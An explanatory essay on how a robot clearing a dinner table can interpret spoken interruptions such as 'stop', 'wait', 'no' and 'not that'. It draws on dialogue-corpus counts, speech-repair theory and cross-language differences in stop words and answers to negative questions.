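# How a robot should interpret "wait", "no" and "not that"

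## What the robot has to decide when someone interrupts

A spoken interruption is speech meant to change what a robot is doing as it does it. People interrupt with short phrases such as "stop", "wait", "no" and "not that", and any robot that shares space with people has to handle them, whether it is an arm bolted to a bench, a powered wheelchair or a humanoid. These phrases are hard to act on because the same word can call for quite different movements. Someone who says "stop" because a hand is in the way wants the robot to freeze, while someone who says it because the table is clean enough means that the robot can finish up and leave. Much recent work on robot learning sets this problem aside. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a humanoid that people can interrupt, notes that leading models typically assume a single instruction that arrives at the start of a task and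 never changes.

A home robot is clearing a table after dinner. The plates are already gone. The robot is carrying a wine glass, still just above the tablecloth, to a tray by the sink. A second glass, a bread basket and some cutlery are still on the table. A person standing within reach of the arm says "no, not that".

In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a real robot was sorting a table into dishes and rubbish when the user said "that's not trash", and it put the bowl back down. That user identified the mistake, but a robot that hears only "No, not that" has to work out whether the user is correcting a mistake or warning of a danger, and if it made a mistake, what the mistake was.

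### Four readings of the same words

An interruption can ask for one of four things, and each has a different consequence for the glass.

| Reading | What the person asks for | The glass | The rest of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Cease all motion now and stay still until released | Stays in the closed gripper, in mid-air if that is where it was | Stays as it is until someone releases the robot |
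| Pause | Suspend the task, remember where it stood, expect to resume | Stays in the gripper or goes down somewhere safe, and remains the next thing to clear | Waits until the robot resumes |
| Abort | Give up the task, with whatever motion that still takes | Goes down on a stable surface, and the gripper lets go | Stays as it is |
| Step correction | Change one step or one detail and carry on with the rest | Goes back to where it stood | The robot clears it, perhaps starting with the bread basket |

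Without more context, most people would probably guess that the person is still drinking and wants a step correction. But if a child's hand has just come up under the robot's arm, the person wants a halt, and lowering the glass back to the table could bring the arm down on the hand. An abort and a step correction both require movement that a halt forbids, so no single response satisfies all four readings.

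Published systems classify interruptions differently. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), interruptible robots usually respond to a new command by stopping or modifying the affected action, then updating the plan. *Robix* (2025), which uses one model for conversation and planning, includes a prompt with a single rule for interruptions, which is to stop the current action and re-plan. That rule works for correcting a step but poorly for a halt, because a person who wants the arm to stay still has not asked for a new plan. Liu and colleagues separate an emergency stop from a change of task, but in their system a change of task first sends the robot back to its initial pose by running its stored movements in reverse. A robot holding a full glass would therefore make a sizeable movement that nobody requested.

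### Three ways to get it wrong

A false positive occurs when the robot acts on an interruption that nobody made. For example, a person says "no, not that" to a partner who is holding up the wrong bottle, and the robot's arm stops with a glass in the air. A false negative occurs when someone does interrupt and the robot carries on, as when a running tap drowns out the words and the robot puts the glass on the tray. A misreading occurs when the robot detects a real interruption but interprets it wrongly. For example, the person wants to keep one glass, and the robot stops clearing the whole table.

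The robot can mistake each of the four readings for any of the other three, and some of these twelve mistakes are much more serious than others. If it pauses when the person meant to correct a step, the person has to say another sentence, but if it treats a halt as a step correction, it moves the arm when someone may be under it.

*Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, makes a related distinction between misunderstandings, where the robot arrives at a wrong interpretation, and non-understandings, where it arrives at none. A misreading is a misunderstanding in this sense. Whether a non-understanding becomes an error depends on what the arm does in the meantime. If the robot asks "sorry?" while still carrying the glass to the tray, the result is a false negative.

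The results from Liu and colleagues show why the errors need separate counts. Their humanoid stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials and switched tasks in 28 of 30 task-switching trials. In the failed switches, the model mistook the new instruction for conversation and answered in words without changing what the robot was doing. The person would experience a false negative, although the model had received the request intact. To train the model, the team inserted an utterance such as "Stop!" at a random point in a recorded task and gave an immediate halt as the correct response, so the model learned that "stop" means halt. Despite the perfect score, the emergency-stop trials did not test whether the model could tell a halt from a pause.

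### From microphone to motor

Between the person's voice and the robot's joints lies a chain of components, and the glass can go astray at any of them.

The robot first has to hear the interruption. Marge and colleagues note that even in a quiet room with one user, the microphone also picks up the robot's motors and voice. A dining room adds running water, cutlery and other people. Noise can mask all of the interruption or only part of it. If the robot misses the first two words of "no, not that", it hears "that", which is closer to an endorsement.

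Next, software has to find words in the sound, and two tools are common. A keyword detector is a small always-on program that listens for a few fixed words and reports a confidence score for each. A speech recogniser transcribes whatever anyone says. On "no, not that", a detector might fire at "no" and miss the rest, while a recogniser would deliver the full phrase somewhat later. Marge and colleagues warned in 2020 that recognisers running on remote servers were often too slow for natural interaction with robots, and that local ones had smaller vocabularies. They also suggested making recognition easier by weighting words according to what the robot is doing. Just after it starts to move, "stop", "wait" and "no" become more probable, and words like "pick" and "lift" less so. This weighting would presumably also produce some extra false positives when a person near a moving arm says something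 that sounds like "no".

Standard speech recognisers also discard pitch, loudness and pace, so a shrieked "no!" and a mild "no" about the choice of cheese produce the same transcript. The discarded information may be the most useful evidence for deciding whether to halt or correct a step.

The robot then has to decide whether the person was talking to it. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this stage on a humanoid. A model receives the speech, the latest camera view and the state of the task, and chooses whether to ignore the event, answer it, start a new plan, or interrupt the active task to request a revised plan. It makes a false positive error if it treats the remark about the wine bottle as meant for the robot, and a false negative error, which a better microphone would not have prevented, if it dismisses the real "no, not that" as table talk.

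The robot chooses between readings only at this point, and in recent robots a large language model often makes the choice. Such a model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Given a transcript of what the person said, a description of the task and a list of the robot's skills, it can write the next step or a question for the person. A vision-language model does the same but also takes camera images as input. The images matter because a transcript alone doesn't show what "that" refers to. Shi and colleagues credit them for their robot responding correctly to "that's not trash".

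A model with good general language ability can still make poor choices at this stage. Liu and colleagues' base model responded correctly to an emergency stop in 0% of cases before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, to direct their robots, it sometimes told them to pick up a new object while the gripper was still full.

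The planner turns the chosen reading into a sequence of steps. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a study of household robots that receive new instructions mid-task, describes what tends to go wrong when a language model rewrites the whole remaining plan after every utterance. The model may reorder unrelated steps, making it unclear how the new plan relates to what the robot has already done. It may also break dependencies between steps or repeat work that the old and new requests have in common. Such a planner could correctly read "no, not that" as a step correction, return the glass, and then put the same glass back on the list of things to clear. The CIRRA planner instead keeps the old sequence and inserts new steps into it. It also marks each step as interruptible at once, at the next safe point, or only on completion. These marks suit ordinary requests, but a halt cannot wait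 for the step to finish.

Many recent robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and language directly into robot movements. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the network usually takes in the current camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints at each step, and puts out low-level commands such as joint velocities. The images change from step to step, but the instruction stays the same throughout. The basic design therefore has no separate input for an interruption, so either another component has to rewrite the instruction or something outside the network has to stop the motion.

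Shi and colleagues used an upper model to rewrite instructions as short commands, such as "grasp the cup", for a lower model. The upper model reconsiders the situation every second, and immediately when the user speaks. When they ran the lower model alone, it did not react to live feedback at all.

Changing the instruction is a poor way to make a robot arm stop. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language-action models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions each. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of them. This is because the training data pair every input with a demonstrated movement and never with staying still. The paper mentions lost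 speech-recognition results and sentences from a nearby conversation as everyday sources of inputs that call for no movement. The experiment tested whether simulated robots start moving, and a robot already in motion might behave differently, but it would still be rash to rely on blanking the instruction to stop one.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a model made nearly the same motion when meaningless letters replaced its instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined the internals of two widely used models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and found them fairly insensitive to rephrasing and to objects that were not there, but strongly affected by empty instructions and directional language. These results are compatible because an empty instruction can change what the arm does without stopping it.

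Robots can also have trouble with the "not" in "not that". In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested instructions such as "give me a tool, except the knife". In simulation, the model π0.5 succeeded on 2.60% of them, and on 88.45% after the team added and trained a small set of extra layers. On real robots, the rate rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. The problem therefore seems fixable, at least for exclusions that the designers have prepared for. But the tests didn't cover phrases like "no, not that", which come halfway through a movement and don't name the excluded object.

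These results favour a stop command that bypasses the language-driven layers. Chen and colleagues' humanoid has an upper layer that converses and plans, a middle layer that holds reusable skills, and a bottom layer that handles sensing, control and safety limits. Stop commands can interrupt motion below the level of the conversational agent. The controller's confirmation shows only that it has handled the command. The robot still needs cameras or joint sensors to check that the glass has stopped moving, because a moving arm takes some time and distance to come to rest. Chen and colleagues state that they offer no hard real-time guarantee.

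### Ambiguous, vague or uncertain

Calling "no, not that" unclear does not fully explain why a robot failed to respond to it properly. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that robotics researchers use the title's three terms almost interchangeably, and propose a fixed meaning for each. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct interpretations, as "pick up the apple" does when there are several apples on the table. It is vague if its boundaries are indeterminate, as in "clean this table thoroughly". A robot is uncertain if it lacks information, for instance because the toy car it should fetch is out of view.

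"No, not that" is ambiguous in two ways. It could have any of the four readings, and "that" could refer to the glass, the tray as its destination, or the way the gripper is squeezing the stem. "Wait a bit" may clearly be a request for a pause, but it doesn't specify how long. The robot may also be uncertain because the tap drowned out half the sentence or the speaker was standing behind the camera, even though the words may have been clear to everyone else in the room.

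Sun and colleagues class speech that a robot misrecognises because of passing noise as "aleatoric ambiguity". They align this with aleatoric uncertainty, which stems from randomness in the environment. For interruptions, it seems better to call this case uncertainty rather than ambiguity, because the person said one thing and the robot misheard it.

The labels matter because each problem has a different remedy. Uncertainty shrinks with more information, which could come from a better microphone or a camera that shows whom the speaker is facing. Vagueness calls for a sensible default that the person can adjust, such as waiting ten seconds and then asking. Ambiguity takes context or a question to resolve. A clearer recording might raise a keyword detector's confidence in "no" from 60% to 99%, but it wouldn't help the robot choose among the four readings.

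## What people mean by "stop", "wait", "no" and "not that"

A robot would be better at guessing which meaning someone intends if it knew how often people intend each one. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) gives some counts for "stop", taken from a collection of conversations with a robot. The collection was later published as *SCOUT* (2024) and holds 278 dialogues and 89,056 utterances.

### 132 uses of "stop"

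In the SCOUT experiments, a human operator at a workstation told a distant robot how to search a building, with tasks such as counting doorways or looking for signs of recent occupation. The robot was a ground vehicle that looked like a small truck. The operator could not watch it directly and relied on its text replies, a floor map that grew as its laser scanner reached new areas, and still photographs on request.

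The operators believed the robot was autonomous, but two hidden experimenters controlled it. One listened to the operator, typed the replies and passed a simplified instruction to the other, who drove the robot with a joystick. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz experiment and use it to learn what people would say to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

*Making Sense of Stop* covers 208 twenty-minute trials and sorts 132 uses of "stop" by how far the robot had got with an instruction when the operator spoke, and by whether the surrounding talk shows a repair. A repair is an attempt to fix a problem in what one party said or the other understood. It could change part of the earlier instruction or replace it entirely.

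| When the operator said "stop" | No sign of repair | Repair that changes the instruction | Repair that starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the original instruction | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| While the two sides were settling what it meant | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| After they had settled it, before the robot moved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| While the robot was carrying it out | 59 | 7 | 5 |
| After the robot finished, before both sides had acknowledged the end | 2 | 0 | 0 |
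| After both sides had acknowledged the end | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Only 71 of the 132 uses of "stop" came while the robot was carrying out an instruction. The others could mislead a robot that reacts to the word alone. Operators put "stop" inside instructions such as "Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall", although the robot would have stopped there anyway. They also used it to separate steps, as in "move forward ten feet, stop, send picture". No operator did either consistently. In the seven repairs made before the robot moved, operators used "stop" to supply missing information. One operator told the robot to move forward and, when it asked how far, answered "until I tell you to stop", which meant that it should start moving and keep going.

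The 14 uses at the end of a movement are harder to interpret. *Making Sense of Stop* treats them as feedback, with the operator confirming that the robot had done what it should. But in its printed example, the driver had already reported "done" when the operator said "stop", and the operator only saw that message afterwards. The "stop" could just as well have been a real attempt to stop the robot that arrived too late.

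The largest group, the 59 uses during movement with no sign of repair, is labelled "halt motion". In this report, a halt means that the robot stays still until someone releases it, so the label doesn't match our definition. One operator asked for a full turn with a photograph every 45 degrees, said "stop" partway round, and then sent the robot towards a red bucket that had appeared in one of the pictures. The operator gave up the turn because something more interesting had come up, which is closer to an abort. The group is also partly a leftover category, because the researchers assumed this sense wherever they found no evidence of trouble. It would therefore include an operator who was unhappy with the robot but moved on without saying so.

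### The next sentence often decides

One of the five fresh starts shows how subtle the judgement can be. An operator looking for shovels told the robot to keep moving until it saw the next one, but the robot replied that the operator was probably more familiar with shovels. The operator then said "move forward ten feet", pausing partway through, and the robot set off. The operator said "stop", the driver reported that the robot had gone nine feet, and the operator asked, "do you see any shovels near you?"

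*Making Sense of Stop* counts this "stop" as the start of a repair because the first instruction had failed, the operator hesitated over the second, and the robot ended up a foot short. The new question reuses none of the movement instruction's words, so the repair is a fresh start. The researchers admit that the operator may simply have ended the movement to get back to the shovels. The shortfall seems especially weak evidence, since the operator spoke before the driver reported it, and the "stop" may have caused it.

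Interpreting "stop" would be harder for a robot than it was for the researchers, because much of their evidence came after the word. In another dialogue, the operator had settled on going straight for five feet, said "okay stop" during the move, and continued with "go east, go east five feet". The repeated "five feet" shows that the operator was changing the direction and keeping the distance, but the robot didn't have that evidence when the operator said "okay stop". The paper therefore recommends that a robot treat any "stop" during an unfinished action as a possible repair, compare the next instruction with the one under way, and combine information from both if they belong together.

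That next sentence can come long after the "stop". *Multifloor Dialogue Structure* (Traum, 2022), a set of lecture slides that includes the "stop" analysis, gives an example in which an operator told the robot to turn and continue to the second doorway. About ten seconds after the robot replied "executing...", the operator said "robot stop". The hidden experimenter took another eight seconds to pass this on to the driver. The operator's next request, for a photograph, came 19 seconds after the "stop". The slides label "robot stop" as a correction, although the photograph request corrects nothing in the earlier instruction.

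*Making Sense of Stop* ends with seven responses a robot must choose from when it hears "stop". Four of them correspond roughly to the four readings.

| Response to "stop" | Nearest reading |
|---|---|
| Bring the current velocity to zero | Halt |
| Halt the current action and later do something unrelated | Abort |
| Pause the current action and resume it later | Pause |
| Pause, then resume a slightly altered action after a correction | Step correction |
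| Ignore the word as redundant with what the robot has done or already plans to do | None, as nothing needs to change |
| Explain or ask for clarification when the command seems inappropriate or unclear | Not yet decided |
| Refrain from repeating a previous or current action | None, as it sets a rule for later |

The last response covers requests like "stop kicking my chair". At the dinner table, someone might say "stop taking the glasses" as the robot sets the first one on the tray. The current movement is harmless and nearly over, and the request is about the second glass. The simplest way to fit this into the four readings is to treat it as a step correction that applies to several steps.

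Ignoring a late "stop" suits the SCOUT robot, which came to rest after every instruction and waited for another. It is much less suitable for a table-clearing robot, whose arm is about to reach for the next glass as the gripper lets go of the last one. A "stop" that seems to arrive after the action may be meant for the movement that follows.

### How far the counts carry over

The researchers call their counts rough because it was hard to judge whether a given "stop" signalled a repair, and they report no measure of agreement between people sorting the same examples. They did not study any other interrupting word. The robot moved slowly, taking about five seconds to a minute per instruction, and nobody who spoke to it was within its reach. The data are therefore of little use for understanding the "stop" that people shout when an arm is about to hit them.

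The rules of the experiment also affected how often people needed to say "stop". When an operator in Traum's slides says "proceed forward", the robot asks how far and suggests giving a distance or an object to move to, so every movement had a planned end. If the robot had accepted "keep going", people would normally have ended a movement by saying "stop", and the count would presumably have been much higher. The 71 uses during movement came from at most 69 hours of trials, or about one an hour.

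A kitchen robot should therefore not be built to assume that 83% of interruptions with "stop" (59 of 71) involve no repair. The timing pattern seems more likely to carry over. A "stop" inside an instruction usually described a stopping point, and repairs to a movement came only once the robot was moving, when the operator could see how it had interpreted the instruction.

### Repairing words and repairing actions

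In a 1977 paper on how people repair problems in conversation, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks distinguished who points out a problem from who fixes it. *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) gives an example of one type of repair from that paper. One speaker asks whether last night was the first time the other met Missus Kelly, the other says "Met whom?", and the first repeats the name. Here the listener points out the problem and the original speaker fixes it. Schegloff and colleagues found a clear preference for speakers repairing their own talk, and linked it to when in a conversation each party gets a chance to start a repair.

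People who interrupt a robot may be correcting what they said or how the robot understood it. If an operator says "stop" as the robot turns right, they may have said "right" but meant "left", or the robot may have misheard. These mistakes look the same from the outside, but returning to the original instruction will help if the robot misheard and repeat the mistake if the operator misspoke.

Repairs within a sentence tend to have a regular structure. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* divides them into the reparandum (the words the speaker replaces), the editing term and the alteration (the replacement). An editing term is a word or phrase, such as "no", "wait" or "actually", that signals a correction. One SCOUT operator said "go", paused, and continued "west...no, uh, go east". Here "go west" is the reparandum, "no, uh" is the editing term and "go east" is the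 alteration.

In a 1983 study of how speakers correct themselves, Levelt distinguished error repairs, where the speaker has used the wrong word or construction, from appropriateness repairs, where the words were correct but too ambiguous for what the speaker meant. According to *Making Sense of Stop*, he found that speakers usually fix errors at once, going back over a few words and replacing the faulty one. Appropriateness repairs more often start afresh and tend to come later, when the speaker sees that the listener has not understood.

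How much of the old instruction a robot should keep depends on whether the words after "no" correct it or start a new request. If someone says "take the glass, no, the basket to the sink", the robot can keep the verb and the destination and swap the object. If the person says "take the glass, no, is there any more bread?", the new words don't clearly replace any part of the instruction. The glass may still need to go to the sink later, or the person may have changed their mind about moving it. A robot that deletes everything before "no" loses information it may need. In "take the glass, no, just move it over there", the word "it" makes sense only if the robot remembers the glass.

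The SCOUT operators used different words for the two kinds of repair. *Making Sense of Stop* reports clear cases of people correcting their own instructions as they spoke, mostly with markers like "uh", but no clear case of them using "stop" to do so. "Stop" introduced a repair only while the robot was moving. A robot can therefore be somewhat more confident that "stop" is about its actions than that "no" is. If the arm is carrying the wine glass and the person says "and then the plates, no, the bowls", the "no" corrects "the plates" and isn't about the glass.

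Traum's slides also give the frequency of repairs of all kinds in 60 SCOUT dialogues. He groups the talk into transactions, each made up of an instruction and everything the two sides said to get it done. Around 11% of transactions contained a repair, which the parties resolved in 9% and abandoned in 2%. Of 11,058 labelled links between utterances, 569 were clarifications and only 50 were corrections by the same speaker. The robot's policy of asking about incomplete instructions probably explains some of that gap. If a robot asked less, people would have to make more of the repairs by interrupting it.

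### "Wait"

"Wait" usually implies that the robot will eventually continue what it is doing, so the word alone suggests a pause but doesn't specify when the pause should end. *Making Sense of Stop* compares this with stop signs. Drivers at a fixed sign wait until the way is clear, whereas drivers stopped by a crossing guard's sign wait until the guard puts it away. "Wait, I'm reaching for the salt" works like the fixed sign, because the robot can carry on once the hand has gone. "Wait" with a raised palm works more like the guard's sign, and the robot should stay put until the person signals otherwise.

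People also use "wait" to object. Someone who says "wait, that's mine" as the robot lifts the wine glass wants the robot to leave the glass. This is a step correction, and a robot that heard only "wait" would pause for a few seconds and then resume the movement the person objected to. In "wait, the other one", "wait" is an editing term and the correction follows it. Someone who shouts "wait!" because the glass is tipping may well want a halt and have no time to explain.

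All of these requests begin with "wait", so a robot that has heard only that word should not carry on as before, but it can't yet determine when or whether it may resume. The next second or two of speech will often make this clear. If the person says nothing more, it is reasonable for the robot to pause and not restart automatically, since resuming too soon repeats the problem, while a longer pause only delays the task.

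"Wait" can also be part of a plan, as in "wait until I've finished, then take the glass", which resembles the 38 uses of "stop" inside original instructions. People also say it to themselves to give themselves time to think, as in "wait, where did I put the corkscrew?", and a robot that stops in response has produced a false positive.

### "No"

"No" rejects something, and the robot has to work out what. If the robot reaches for the wine glass and the person says "no", they may object to clearing the table at all, because dinner isn't over, or only to the choice of glass. The first objection calls for an abort, or a pause until dinner ends, and the second for a step correction. The robot can't distinguish the two from the word or the position of its arm, because both are the same in either case.

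When a robot talks, people can reject what it says as well as what it does. In one of Traum's examples, the robot notes that the operator often asks for a photograph after a movement, and offers to send one each time. The operator accepts, but a "no" would have rejected only the offer, and the robot should have continued any movement in progress. Similarly, if a table-clearing robot says "I'll do the cutlery next" while carrying a glass to the sink, "no" could refer to the cutlery or the glass.

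The wording of the robot's question can reverse the meaning of "no". If the robot asks "Have you finished with this glass?", "no" means the glass should stay. If it asks "You don't need this any more?", "no" probably means the robot can take it. A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by having the robot replace yes-or-no questions during a movement with questions such as "Tray or table?". The answer is much harder to mistake for an interruption.

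After the robot has stopped, "no" may also be an objection to the stop. Someone who sees the arm freeze because of a remark meant for another guest might say "no, no, carry on". *Making Sense of Stop* mentions that a person could similarly tell a robot to "stop stopping", meaning that it should keep up its speed. A robot that always treats "no" as a reason for more caution would stay still while the person tries to get it moving again.

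Timing helps separate these cases, though not perfectly. A "no" just after the robot finishes speaking is more likely to answer what it said, and a "no" in the middle of a silent reach is more likely to be about the reach. Timing is a much weaker clue when the robot talks while it moves.

### "Not that"

"Not that" is more specific than "no" because it picks out what the person is rejecting, but it doesn't say what they want instead. In Traum's example, a customer orders a small Coke and the waiter replies "no coke, pepsi", rejecting one drink and naming another. "Not that" only rejects, so in speech repair terms it marks a reparandum (the part to be replaced) without supplying an alteration (the replacement).

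The omission matters more when more alternatives remain. If the table holds only a glass and a bread basket and the person has asked the robot to remove one of them, rejecting the glass leaves the basket. If the table also holds a second glass and some cutlery, "not that" leaves three possibilities. When the task is to clear everything, the robot may not need a replacement.

The robot still has to decide how far the rejection extends. The user who told Shi and colleagues' robot "that's not trash" gave a reason that could apply to similar objects, but someone who says only "not that" gives no reason. Suppose the person says it when the robot reaches for one of two glasses. If they are still drinking from that glass, the rejection covers only that one, but if the glasses are too delicate for the robot's gripper, it covers both. The robot can leave the first glass alone and ask a short question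 before touching the second, which it might break if it wrongly assumes the rejection covers only the first.

The robot's action when the person speaks can narrow down the meaning of "that". "Not that" probably refers to the object if the robot is reaching for it, but may refer to the destination if the glass is nearing the tray. People need time to notice a problem and speak, so the robot may already have moved on to the next part of the action. If it keeps a short record of its recent movements, it can consider the grasp it made a second ago as well as its current movement.

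## The same interruptions in other languages

English speakers can use "stop" for almost any of the four readings. Other languages divide the readings among their words differently, so translating an English word list changes how much the robot can infer from each word.

Japanese has separate everyday words that roughly match a halt, an abort and a pause. *Tomare*, the word on Japanese stop signs, is the command form of a verb meaning to come to rest. *Yamete* comes from a verb meaning to give up an activity, and *matte* means "wait". A robot can make a better first guess from these words than from "stop". But people also cry *yamete* when something is hurting them, and a robot that takes it as an abort may still move its arm to put the glass down.

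The Hindi word *ruko* can mean either "stop" or "wait". A developer who translates an English list with separate entries for the two may get *ruko* twice. If the software allows only one reading per word, the developer has to drop one of the entries.

Many of these words also change form depending on who is addressed. To say "stop" in Spanish, someone on familiar terms with the robot would say *para*, someone more formal would say *pare*, and an Argentine would probably say *pará*, stressed on the last syllable. Hindi has *ruk*, *ruko* and *rukiye*, in rising order of politeness. Developers can't know how polite people will be to a robot, and a keyword detector trained on one form may miss the others.

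Word order matters if the robot starts interpreting before the sentence is over. The negation comes first in "no, not that", but last in the Japanese equivalent, *sore ja nai*, which starts with the word for "that". German commands can also end with the negation. *Nimm das Glas nicht* means "don't take the glass", but a robot that interprets it before hearing the last word would understand "take the glass".

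Gestures vary between regions too. Holmberg's *The syntax of yes and no* describes a wave with the arm stretched out, the palm down and the wrist flexing. Most Europeans and North Americans would take it as a request to keep away, but people across a region from North Africa to India use it to beckon someone closer. A robot that uses its camera to interpret an unclear word could therefore approach someone who is waving it away.

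### Stop words in ordinary talk

Some interrupting words also appear in sentences that have nothing to do with the robot, or sound like other words that concern it. Either can make the robot detect an interruption that didn't happen or misinterpret what was said.

| Word | What a robot might take it for | What else it means |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish *para* | "Stop!" | "For" or "in order to" |
| Spanish *alto* | "Halt!" | "Tall" or "high" |
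| German *halt* | "Stop!" | "Hold", or a filler close to "just" |
| Polish and Czech *no* | English "no" | "Yeah" or "well" |
| Japanese *no* | English "no" | A particle that marks possession, among other uses |
| Greek *nai* | Czech *ne*, "no" | "Yes" |

A keyword detector matches sounds without analyzing grammar, so it can't tell the Spanish command *para* ("stop") from the preposition *para* ("for"). At a dinner table, the preposition appears in *la copa es para Ana* ("the glass is for Ana"), and it even starts the sentence when a guest turns down wine with *para mí, no*. Raising the detector's confidence threshold does little good, because it has correctly identified the word. Stress is a better clue, since Spanish speakers stress the command and not the preposition. Switching the command to *alto* ("halt") causes a similar problem when someone asks for *el vaso alto*, the tall glass.

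A speech recogniser can use the rest of the sentence to interpret *para*. If *Ana* comes next, nobody has asked the robot to stop. But the recogniser must wait to find out whether another word is coming, and someone who shouts *¡para!* needs the arm to stop before that wait is over.

The German filler *halt* usually sits in the middle of a sentence, as in *das ist halt so* ("that's just how it is"), while the command *halt* ("stop") tends to come first or alone. A robot could tell most cases apart by position, but *halt mal das Glas* ("hold the glass a moment") also begins with *halt*. Mistaking this request for "stop" is fairly harmless, since a robot that freezes with its gripper closed around the glass is still holding it.

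Polish and Czech *no* cause a different problem for a multilingual recogniser, which typically estimates the language from the audio. A single syllable provides little evidence for that estimate. If the recogniser identifies a Polish *no* as English, it produces a correctly spelled refusal, and a planner that receives only the text cannot detect the error. The robot then stops even though the person agreed with it. Greek *nai* ("yes") sounds much like the Czech for "no", so confusing the two languages reverses the answer. In Japanese, *watashi no gurasu* ("my glass") would trigger an English detector for "no" although nobody has refused anything.

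Restricting the recogniser to the languages that people in the building speak removes many of these errors. Passing the language estimate to the planner along with the words also helps, because the planner can then treat a lone *no* from a Polish speaker as ambiguous. A household that speaks both English and Polish will still have the problem, so the robot needs to take into account what the person says next.

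In English, too, "no" sounds the same as "know", so "I know" can trigger an English detector as easily as *para mí* triggers a Spanish one.

### "Shouldn't I continue?" "No."

Suppose a robot has stopped with its arm still above the table and asks, "Shouldn't I continue?" Most English speakers who answer "no" would mean that the robot should leave the glass. In many other languages, the same answer could mean that it should continue.

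Linguists distinguish two systems for answering negative questions. In a polarity-based system, "no" goes with a negative answer and "yes" with a positive one. In a truth-based system, "yes" means that the negative statement in the question is true, and "no" means that it is false. In Holmberg's example, the question is whether Johan does not drink coffee. To say that he doesn't, a Swedish speaker uses the word for "no" and a Cantonese speaker the word for "yes". Both systems are common. *On truth and polarity in negation processing* (2023) cites Holmberg's count of 44 languages reported to be truth-based and 49 reported not to be.

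| The robot asks | "No" in a polarity-based system | "No" in a truth-based system |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I continue?" | Don't continue | Don't continue |
| "Should I not continue?" | Don't continue | Continue |
| "Shouldn't I continue?" | Don't continue | Depends on how the person takes the question |

The last row is uncertain because there are two sorts of negative question. Someone who asks "Isn't this the road to Lund?" usually believes that it is and wants to check. "Is this not the road to Lund?" suggests that the speaker has begun to doubt it. Holmberg finds that people can answer the first sort as they would a plain question. "Shouldn't I continue?" has the same form as the first sort, so an English "no" is fairly safe.

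Translation can remove that safety. According to Holmberg, Thai has no negative questions that expect a positive answer. The Thai question would therefore have to be whether it is right that the robot should not continue. A person who answers *mây chây*, "not right", is telling the robot to continue.

A bare "yes" can be ambiguous even in English. If the robot asks "Should I not continue?" and the person says "yes", they may mean that it should stay put or that it should go on. Swedish, German and French each have a word for contradicting a negative question: *jo*, *doch* and *si*. A robot that listens only for *ja* and *nein* would miss *doch*, which here clearly means that it should continue.

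A table of each language's answer system would not fully solve the problem. *Is Mandarin Chinese a Truth-Based Language?* (2016) questions the classification of Mandarin, one of the standard examples of a truth-based language. According to *Yes or no, or how to answer a negative question*, the same Czech answer words can express a positive or a negative answer, depending on how the negation in the question works.

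Language models have the same trouble with their own answers. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about the morality of short stories. In one condition, the model had to begin its sentence with "yes" or "no", and the researchers compared that word with what the rest of the sentence asserted. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Stronger judge models rechecked the conflicting replies to negative questions and agreed with the original reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of cases.

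The wording of the question had a large effect even within English. After "Don't you think?", the models' opening word followed the polarity-based system 99% of the time, but after "Do you not agree?" and its counterpart with "oppose", it did so only 22% of the time. For one Japanese question, three models leaned towards one system and three towards the other. Replacing the model inside a robot could therefore change what its "yes" means. Huang and colleagues measured how models answer, not how they understand people's answers, so the 31.3% is not an estimate of how often a robot would misunderstand a person. But that figure does make it unwise to rely on the model to interpret a bare "no".

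The robot should again ask a question that names the choices, such as "Carry on, or leave the glass?", because the answer means the same under both systems. Huang and colleagues found something similar with models. When each option was a letter attached to a full statement, negating the question did not make the letter contradict the model's sentence.

Naming the actions also suits languages that rarely use a word for "yes". In Holmberg's survey of 129 languages, about half answer by repeating the verb. In his Finnish example, the reply to "Can I put the milk in the fridge?" is *voit*, "you can", which a detector that recognizes only "yes" and "no" would miss.

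When a robot offers two answers to a question, they should share as few words as possible. Mandarin speakers often ask a question by following a verb with its negation, and the listener answers with one of the two. If a robot asks *yào bu yào* ("want or not want?") and a running tap drowns out the first syllable of *búyào* ("don't want"), the robot will hear *yào* ("want") and mistake a refusal for a request. "Carry on" and "leave the glass" are much harder to confuse.

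The robot should take the same care with its own replies. If someone asks "You're not taking that, are you?", it should say "I'll leave the glass here" rather than "yes" or "no", because the person may not share its convention for those words.

### Asking for clarification

Languages differ much less in how people ask for clarification than in their words for "stop". Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. The speakers were relatives and friends, often eating or preparing food. The researchers found 2,053 requests for clarification, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

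In every language studied, people used three main types of request for clarification. They could signal a problem without locating it ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the other person to confirm ("She had a boy?"). A robot that catches only part of an interruption can likewise ask "Sorry?", "Which one?" or "The wine glass?"

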